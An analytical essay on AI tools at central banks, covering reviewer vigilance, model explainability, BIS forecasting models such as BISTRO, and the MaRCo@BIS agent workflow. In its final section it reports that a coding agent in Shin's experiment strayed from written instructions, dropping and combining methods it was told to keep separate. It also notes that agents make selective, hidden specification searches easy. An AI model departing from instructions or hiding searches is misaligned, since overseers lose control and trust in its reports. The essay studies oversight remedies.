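Suppose an agent checks 1,000 transactions, ten of which contain errors, and flags nine of those ten. Someone who reviews only the flagged transactions will confirm nine errors and never see the tenth. Rechecking 50 of the other 991 at random would give the reviewer about a 5% chance of finding it. For an even chance, the reviewer would have to recheck half of them, which would use up much of the time the agent had saved. Random checks are still worthwhile because, over many batches, they show how often the agent misses errors.

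In a footnote, Pérez-Cruz and Shin suggest testing a model on whole tasks to find its weak points and adding human checks there. They would like even a copilot to complete several steps between checks. They did not test copilots because the results would depend partly on the user's skill. That makes it harder to compare models fairly, but it is also a reason for a central bank to test copilots, since it will rely on the person and the model together.

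People may also check a tool's output poorly. If the tool is right 99 times out of 100, most checks find no errors, and it is easy to stop looking closely. Fluent answers make this worse. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that users have come to trust language models without knowing how they work. A model's written reasoning can add unwarranted trust, because it need not match the process that produced the answer.

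Bell and colleagues do not say how to keep checkers alert. For governance, they refer to the BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025), written by a group of central banks in the Americas. Altiorem's summary of that report, also titled *Governance of AI adoption in central banks*, lists overconfidence in AI output as a risk. According to Finextra's *BIS issues guidance for deployment of AI in central banks*, the group recommends the "three lines of defence" that many banks already use. The staff who use a tool manage its risks, a separate risk department oversees them, and internal auditors check both.

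This arrangement gives more people a chance to notice a problem, but people in all three lines can trust the same tool too much. A central bank could measure how alert its reviewers are by inserting known errors into the output and counting how many they catch. Central Banking's *Central banks must not outsource critical thinking to AI* reports that speakers at a London meeting in June 2026 were still warning central banks against handing their critical thinking to the new tools.

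### Models that nobody can fully explain

Commercial banks use models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold against losses. Regulators expect a bank's board and its independent validators to understand the assumptions and limits of these models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six sets of guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Many never mention explainability but set requirements a bank can't meet without it.

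Complex models get a higher risk rating and therefore stricter checks, so the requirements for explanation are highest for the models that are hardest to explain. Outside suppliers add to the difficulty. In a 2024 UK survey, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties. US and Japanese guidelines let banks adapt their checks for suppliers' models. Under the guidelines in the Emirates, a supplier's model is unfit for use if the bank does not fully understand it.

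Several techniques explain a model's output after the fact. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered a decision. For example, a bank that refused a loan to someone earning £30,000 would have granted it if they had earned £45,000. SHAP divides a prediction among the model's inputs. It adds them one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each.

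Suppose a model estimates an applicant's chance of default at 5% with no information about her, 8% with only her income, 11% with only her debts and 20% with both. Income adds 3 percentage points if it comes first and 9 if it comes second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 6. Debts get 9 by the same method. The two figures correctly add up to the 15-point increase, but they don't show that 6 of those points come from the combination of this income with these debts.

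Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that such explanations can be inaccurate, change drastically after a small change in the data, and mislead while looking plausible. They recommend using several techniques together and setting stricter standards for riskier uses. A bank that chooses a complex model should also show how much better it performs than a simpler one.

Their boldest proposal is to let banks use some models that fall slightly short of the standard, provided they perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, regulators could require frequent testing, continuous monitoring, more human oversight and automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions.

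Models that calculate a bank's required capital would face stricter rules. Regulators could allow them only for certain kinds of risk, or set a higher output floor. Under Basel III, the international rules on bank capital, this floor stops a bank's own models from reducing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure under the standard method. A higher floor would limit the damage if an AI model underestimated risk, but it would also limit the reward for developing a better model.

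It is hard to prove that one model clearly outperforms another on loans, because defaults cluster in recessions and a model's data may include few recessions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest comparing models across very different scenarios. This helps, but it can't replace the experience of a real recession. They also acknowledge a Canadian report that questions whether complex models always predict better.

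Human oversight is a doubtful substitute for an explanation of how a model reached its result. Without one, a reviewer can only judge whether the result looks reasonable. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Dutch regulators, who note that AI's counterintuitive estimates of credit risk sometimes prove better than traditional ones. A reviewer who rejects every such estimate loses the benefit of the model, but accepting them all would defeat the purpose of the review. Testing predictions against outcomes and being ready to switch the model off seem more reliable because neither depends on the reviewer's intuition.

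Explainability already matters in practice to banks. CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss legal commentary, notes that Switzerland's financial regulator made explainability a key point in its December 2024 AI guidance.

### Capacity and pooling

Central banks are interested in AI. In *AI readiness in central banks*, a report for the BIS's Irving Fisher Committee on statistics, Cova (2026) attributes this interest to the wide range of work AI could support. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), economics departments rated AI's effect on their work at three out of five on average, almost 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024.

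Central banks' capacity to use AI is less certain. In April 2025 the BIS committee reported that many were still in the first phase of adoption. NDTV's *World's Central Banks Are Wary Of AI, Struggling To Quit The Dollar* describes a survey by a small working group of ten central banks that manage about $6.5 trillion. The survey found that AI was not a core part of operations at most central banks, and that those that had gone furthest with it were the most cautious.

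The shortage is worse in poorer countries. Devdiscourse quotes Harish Natarajan of the World Bank as saying that authorities in emerging economies often lack the data and skills to adopt AI. The report he was helping to launch nevertheless urges regulators to keep up with the banks they supervise by using agents that act without human oversight. Bell and colleagues, by contrast, insist on a human in the loop. Such agents would help understaffed regulators most, but those regulators also have the fewest people to check the agents' work.

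BIS reports not written by Pérez-Cruz propose that central banks pool resources. The 2024 annual report calls for a "community of practice" in which they share knowledge and tools. In a report to the G20 in October 2025, the BIS argued that collaboration would bring economies of scale and reduce the need for staff and computing infrastructure. The case is strongest for small central banks. A ten-person AI team would be 5% of the staff at one with 200 employees, but 0.2% at one with 5,000.

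Central banks can readily share code, training courses, test questions and models built on public data. Confidential data are harder to share, and using the same model exposes banks to the same errors. If twenty central banks used the same forecasting model, they might all miss the same turning point, and the agreement between their forecasts would reassure them. Each bank would still need people who knew its own economy well enough to challenge the model's forecasts.

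## AI tools for market monitoring, forecasting and econometrics, 2025 to 2026

Between September 2025 and November 2026, Pérez-Cruz published three tools for central bankers, two of them with colleagues. The first forecasts stress in currency markets. The second, BISTRO, is a general forecasting model. The third, MaRCo@BIS, is a set of files that guides a coding agent through econometric work.

### Stress in currency markets

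Aquilina, Araujo, Pérez-Cruz and two colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets*, tried to forecast trouble in currency trading about three months ahead. They measured stress by the gap between two prices that should be equal. For example, a trader can exchange euros for yen directly or through dollars. If a euro buys 1.10 dollars and a dollar buys 150 yen, the indirect route gives 165 yen. If the direct price is 165.02 yen, a trader can make 0.02 yen per euro at almost no risk by selling euros for yen directly and buying them back through dollars. Traders normally close such gaps within seconds, so large or lasting gaps suggest that something is stopping them.

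The team calculated the gap every minute, took its standard deviation for each day and averaged the daily figures over 20 days. They then trained a recurrent neural network to forecast this average for a 20-day period starting 60 business days later. This type of network processes data in order and retains information from earlier days. The inputs were more than 100 daily series, such as share indices, bond yields and the cost of trading currencies.

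The network also gives each input a weight, which changes daily. When the network forecasts stress and the weight on, say, euro-dollar options has jumped, an analyst uses the language model to search the news for that subject. In a case study, searches limited by date found discussions of the causes of stress about three months before it occurred. This is weak evidence that the method would work in real time, because the researchers already knew which episodes to examine and the language model may have been trained on text about them. The weights also often change when no stress follows. Aquilina and colleagues recommend using the language model to complement human judgement, not as a forecaster.

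Aquilina and colleagues trained the network on data up to the end of 2020 and tested it on 2021 to 2024. The benchmark was an autoregressive model, which forecasts a series from its own past values and here mostly repeated the latest one. The network's errors were larger than the benchmark's, both overall and on ten dates of market stress, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. They call the difference small, but it is 39% of the standard deviation of the series they were forecasting.

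The researchers give more weight to another test, in which the network's forecasts accounted for 53% of the variation in the actual values. The network was therefore better at predicting when stress would rise and fall than how high it would be. When its forecast rose by one unit, the actual value rose by about half a unit on average. An analyst could correct for this, but the researchers estimated the correction from the test period, so nobody could have applied it when the forecasts were made.

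The forecasts rose before the UK pension fund crisis of September 2022 and the bank failures of March 2023. They missed the start of the Covid-19 crisis even though the training data included it. Aquilina and colleagues attribute this to the crisis having begun outside finance. In the Mexico City speech *Using machine learning to monitor financial markets*, Gelos (2025) presented this research as evidence that machine learning makes such forecasts more accurate. An earlier BIS study of other models supports that claim, but this network's results do not.

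### How BISTRO makes a forecast

*Introducing BISTRO* (Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), whose five authors include Pérez-Cruz and Hyun Song Shin, presents the BIS Time-series Regression Oracle, a single model for different forecasting questions. Its parameters stay fixed, so the user only has to supply the data, whereas economists usually build a separate model for each question and estimate its parameters from the relevant data. BISTRO is a transformer, like current language models, but it predicts the next stretch of numbers in a series instead of the next word.

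The team started from Moirai, a forecasting model that other researchers had trained on 27 billion observations, mostly from energy, transport and climate. Only about 0.1% came from economics and finance. Moirai forecast economic series poorly, and supplying related series had little effect on its forecasts. The team therefore fine-tuned it on 4,925 BIS series from 63 economies, including exchange rates, prices, interest rates and national accounts. Training the same network on the BIS data alone gave worse results, which suggests that some of what Moirai had learned from other fields was useful.

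Economic data arrive at different intervals, so BISTRO puts every series on a daily calendar and repeats the latest figure until a new one is published. Second-quarter GDP, for example, first appears on its release date in the third quarter. BISTRO then cuts each series into patches of 32 days, which serve the same purpose as words in a language model. Twenty years of inflation data make 228 patches, and a forecast for the next year takes 12.

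To forecast one patch, BISTRO weighs the information in the others. The weight that patch *j* of series *s* receives in the calculation for patch *i* of series *r* is:

$$\alpha_{rs,ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_{ri}^{T}R_{i-j}k_{sj}+u_{rs}\right)}{\sum_{t,l}\exp\left(q_{ri}^{T}R_{i-l}k_{tl}+u_{rt}\right)}$$

*q* and *k* are the query and key, as in a language model. *R* encodes how far apart in time the two patches are. *u* has one learned value when both patches belong to the same series and another when they don't. Two values are enough for any number of series, so a user can add oil prices or exchange rates without changing the model.

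In training, the team took up to 14 series at a time, hid the last 1.5% to 7% of the patches in some of them and adjusted the model to predict the hidden values. Repeating figures daily could have made this too easy, because the same quarterly figure might appear in both the visible and hidden patches, so the team excluded such repeats from the scoring.

### The 2021 inflation surge

*BISTRO* (2026), a shorter article in the BIS's *Quarterly Review*, uses the inflation surge of 2021 as its main example. Perez-Cruz and Shin had earlier given the surge as an example of a turning point. The article compares US inflation forecasts from BISTRO, Moirai and an AR(1) model, the simplest kind of autoregressive model. All three used the previous 240 months of inflation to forecast the next 12.

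An AR(1) model always forecasts that inflation will return to its long-run average, because it assumes that a fixed share of the gap closes each month. If the average is 2%, inflation is now 5% and 90% of the gap remains after each month, the forecast for a year ahead is 2 + 3 × 0.9^12, or about 2.8%.

In March 2021, BISTRO, Moirai and the AR(1) model all forecast that inflation would settle near 2%. In June, after inflation had begun to rise, the AR(1) model forecast a gradual decline and Moirai a faster one, but BISTRO forecast that the higher inflation would persist. In September, when inflation seemed to have levelled off, BISTRO forecast a slower decline than the other two. In December, it forecast that inflation would rise and then stay high, which was close to what happened. BISTRO therefore missed the start of the surge but predicted its persistence, which was the main point in dispute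 among economists at the time.

However, BISTRO's training data included 2021 and 2022. Koyuncu and colleagues reply that the data were unlabelled and gave inflation as monthly changes, whereas the example used annual rates. They add that a model that had memorised the surge would have reproduced it exactly. When they repeated the exercise with monthly changes, BISTRO's forecasts again differed from the actual figures.

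This and the failure in March are good evidence against exact memorisation. But BISTRO could have learned something less specific from those years, for example that when prices start to rise quickly in many countries, they keep rising. A forecaster in June 2021 could not have learned that from 2021. Training a version on data up to the end of 2020 and repeating the forecasts would show whether BISTRO benefited from this.

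### Accuracy in other years

For their main tests, Koyuncu and colleagues left 1995, 2005, 2015 and the period from 2023 out of the fine-tuning data. They divided each model's typical error (the root mean squared error) by that of the AR(1) model, so a figure below 1 means the model was more accurate than AR(1). For US inflation 12 months ahead, BISTRO scored 0.48, so its typical error was about half that of AR(1).

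The averages across countries are less impressive. The forecast horizons are 1, 3, 6 and 12 months for inflation and unemployment, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 quarters for GDP.

| | Shortest horizon | Second | Third | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, BISTRO | 1.17 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Inflation, Moirai | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.69 |
| Unemployment, BISTRO | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.23 |
| Unemployment, Moirai | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.57 |
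| GDP growth, BISTRO | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 1.44 |
| GDP growth, Moirai | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 2.12 |

BISTRO is clearly better than Moirai for unemployment and GDP, and better than AR(1) at all but the longest horizon. For inflation one month ahead, it did worse than AR(1) in 47 of the 59 economies tested (counting the euro area as one). A few very bad results, such as 8.15 for Russian GDP and 3.87 for Swedish inflation, raise the averages at the longest horizon. But even the median for 12-month inflation is about 0.94 in the country figures, a modest gain and a smaller one than the paper's text reports (0.85). The average also hides failures in important economies such as the US, where BISTRO's GDP forecasts were more than 30% less accurate than AR(1)'s for each of the first three quarters ahead.

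Few of the improvements are statistically significant, and the significant ones are mostly at short and medium horizons. The good result for US inflation a year ahead is therefore weak evidence.

Leaving out the test years also does not fully recreate a forecaster's position, because the model can still be trained on data from later years. The version of BISTRO that forecast 2005 was trained on data from the 2008 financial crisis and the 2021 inflation. Only the last test period comes after all the fine-tuning data, and the *BISTRO* article reports quite large errors in that period for the UK and New Zealand. Neither publication compares BISTRO with a central bank's own forecasts, which draw on several models and staff judgement.

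Koyuncu and colleagues suggest treating BISTRO's output as a strong first estimate. They add that economists could use it as a benchmark, because a purpose-built model that can't beat it may need more work. The results support this use if economists keep the AR(1) model as a second benchmark.

### Scenarios and nowcasts

A conditional forecast uses the data available on the day plus a future path that the user assumes for another variable. Koyuncu and colleagues forecast US inflation with oil prices on their actual path, then 3% lower, 3% higher and 9% higher. Lowering oil prices by 3% changed the inflation forecast less than raising them by 3%, and raising them by 9% had more than three times the effect of raising them by 3%. Moirai's forecasts hardly changed across the four oil price paths.

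These differences reflect how oil prices and inflation have moved together, not the effect of one on the other. In the article's example, BISTRO forecasts higher inflation when a user assumes higher interest rates, because central banks have usually raised rates when inflation was high. A policymaker who misread this forecast as the effect of a rate rise would conclude that raising rates increases inflation, the opposite of the usual view. BISTRO therefore can't tell a central bank what effect its own decision would have, which is what the bank most needs to know.

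The article also reverses the exercise and forecasts the US policy rate from the actual path of inflation. With data from 2011 to 2022, when rates were mostly near zero, BISTRO forecast that they would stay there. With data going back to 1986, it forecast a rise that was slightly steeper at first than the actual one. The authors present this as evidence that BISTRO makes good use of long histories. It also shows how much the forecast depends on the period the user chooses, and in 2022 a user would not have known which period was right.

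BISTRO's design also suits nowcasting, because it can combine daily, monthly and quarterly data and takes account of release dates. The article recommends it for many nowcasting problems, but the published accuracy tests cover only forecasts based on a series' own past values, so they do not show whether BISTRO can use this week's data to estimate this quarter's GDP. The tests also do not account for data revisions, which matter for GDP because the first published figure often changes. BISTRO may be useful for nowcasting, but its poor results for inflation one month ahead are a reason to test it first.

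### MaRCo@BIS

BISTRO produces forecasts, but much of a central bank economist's work is choosing a model, writing code to estimate it and interpreting the result. On 12 November 2026, Perez-Cruz (2026) introduced a tool for this work in *MaRCo@BIS*. MaRCo, short for MAcroeconometric Research Companion, consists of plain-text workflow files, a verified dictionary of standard model specifications and a tested reference library. An off-the-shelf coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) reads all three.

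The workflow files can stop an agent from skipping steps, such as checking the units of the data before estimating anything. The files are plain text, so an economist who doesn't program can read and correct them.

The dictionary addresses a different problem, which is that a language model may recall a standard equation almost correctly. Take the Taylor rule, a well-known formula for setting interest rates:

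$$i = 2 + \pi + 0.5(\pi - 2) + 0.5y$$

Here *i* is the interest rate, *π* is inflation and *y* is the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level. If inflation rises by 1 point, the rule raises the interest rate by 1.5 points. An agent that left out the first *π* would produce a similar-looking equation that raises the rate by only 0.5 points, less than the rise in inflation. The program would still run without an error message. Copying the equation from a verified dictionary would prevent this mistake.

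A tested library protects against coding errors if the agent uses its programs or checks new ones against them. An agent writing a forecasting program from scratch might, for example, shift a series by one month in the wrong direction, which would let the model use the figure it is supposed to predict.

Other developers have built stricter versions of these safeguards. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026), a system for economic theory, also has a library of standard models. It checks whether a proposed model belongs to its stated family and requires a statement of what the model adds. In *Econstellar* (2026), a research tool for financial econometrics, the language model chooses an analysis and explains the result, but separate software calculates every number. This prevents invented figures but limits users to the analyses the developers have included. A coding agent can write new programs, so it is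 more flexible but needs more checking.

Pérez-Cruz's abstract describes the parts of MaRCo@BIS but gives no test results. One could test it by having an agent reproduce published research with and without the three components. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) showed in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* that such reproduction is possible on a large scale. They ran a language model on the data and code from 4,452 economics articles, and it flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 of them. This also suggests that the agent's work should be compared with that of ordinary economists, which also contains many errors.

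### Searches that nobody sees

An analysis can mislead even when its equations and code are correct. Economists choose which years, variables and methods to use, and someone who tries many combinations and reports only the best result will often find a pattern that isn't there. If an economist runs 20 independent tests for an effect that doesn't exist, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Minchul Shin's *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, August 2026) warns that coding agents make such searches fast, cheap and easy to hide.

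His remedy is to let the agent search but log every result, including failures. The agent follows a written instruction file and may edit only one program. A second program, which the agent is not allowed to change, scores each attempt. After the search, the researcher tests the winning method once on data the agent did not have.

Shin tried this on a problem from his earlier research: how best to combine 23 professional forecasts of euro area growth. The simple average is known to be hard to beat. He had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run three separate searches. The table gives the winning methods' errors relative to the simple average.

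| Search | Attempts | Error in the search period (2000–2016) | Error on new data (2017–2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| Second | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| Third | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

Every method performed much better during the search than on new data, where the third did worse than the simple average. The first two methods' gains on new data are not statistically significant, though 36 quarters are too few for a powerful test.

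The log also showed that the agent had strayed from its instructions. Shin had asked for a way to tune one method and told the agent not to combine it with others. The second search largely abandoned that method for a ranking of the forecasters, and the third combined it with another. This happened partly because the instructions also encouraged "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. But Shin concludes more generally that written instructions do not bind an agent the way code does.

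This lesson applies to MaRCo@BIS, whose workflow files are written instructions. Its dictionary gives the agent a standard specification to start from, which leaves fewer choices to make and makes any departure easier to notice. But the agent could still try the same standard model on 50 combinations of countries and years and report the most striking result. The tested library would not prevent this, because all of those results could be correctly calculated.

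A central bank could add Shin's log and locked scoring program to MaRCo@BIS fairly easily, because his method also runs on ordinary coding agents. Fresh data for the final test are harder to obtain. Shin's 36 quarters took nine years to accumulate, and an agent's language model may already have learned what happened in them. Economists also can't use those quarters as an independent test once they have used them to choose between methods.
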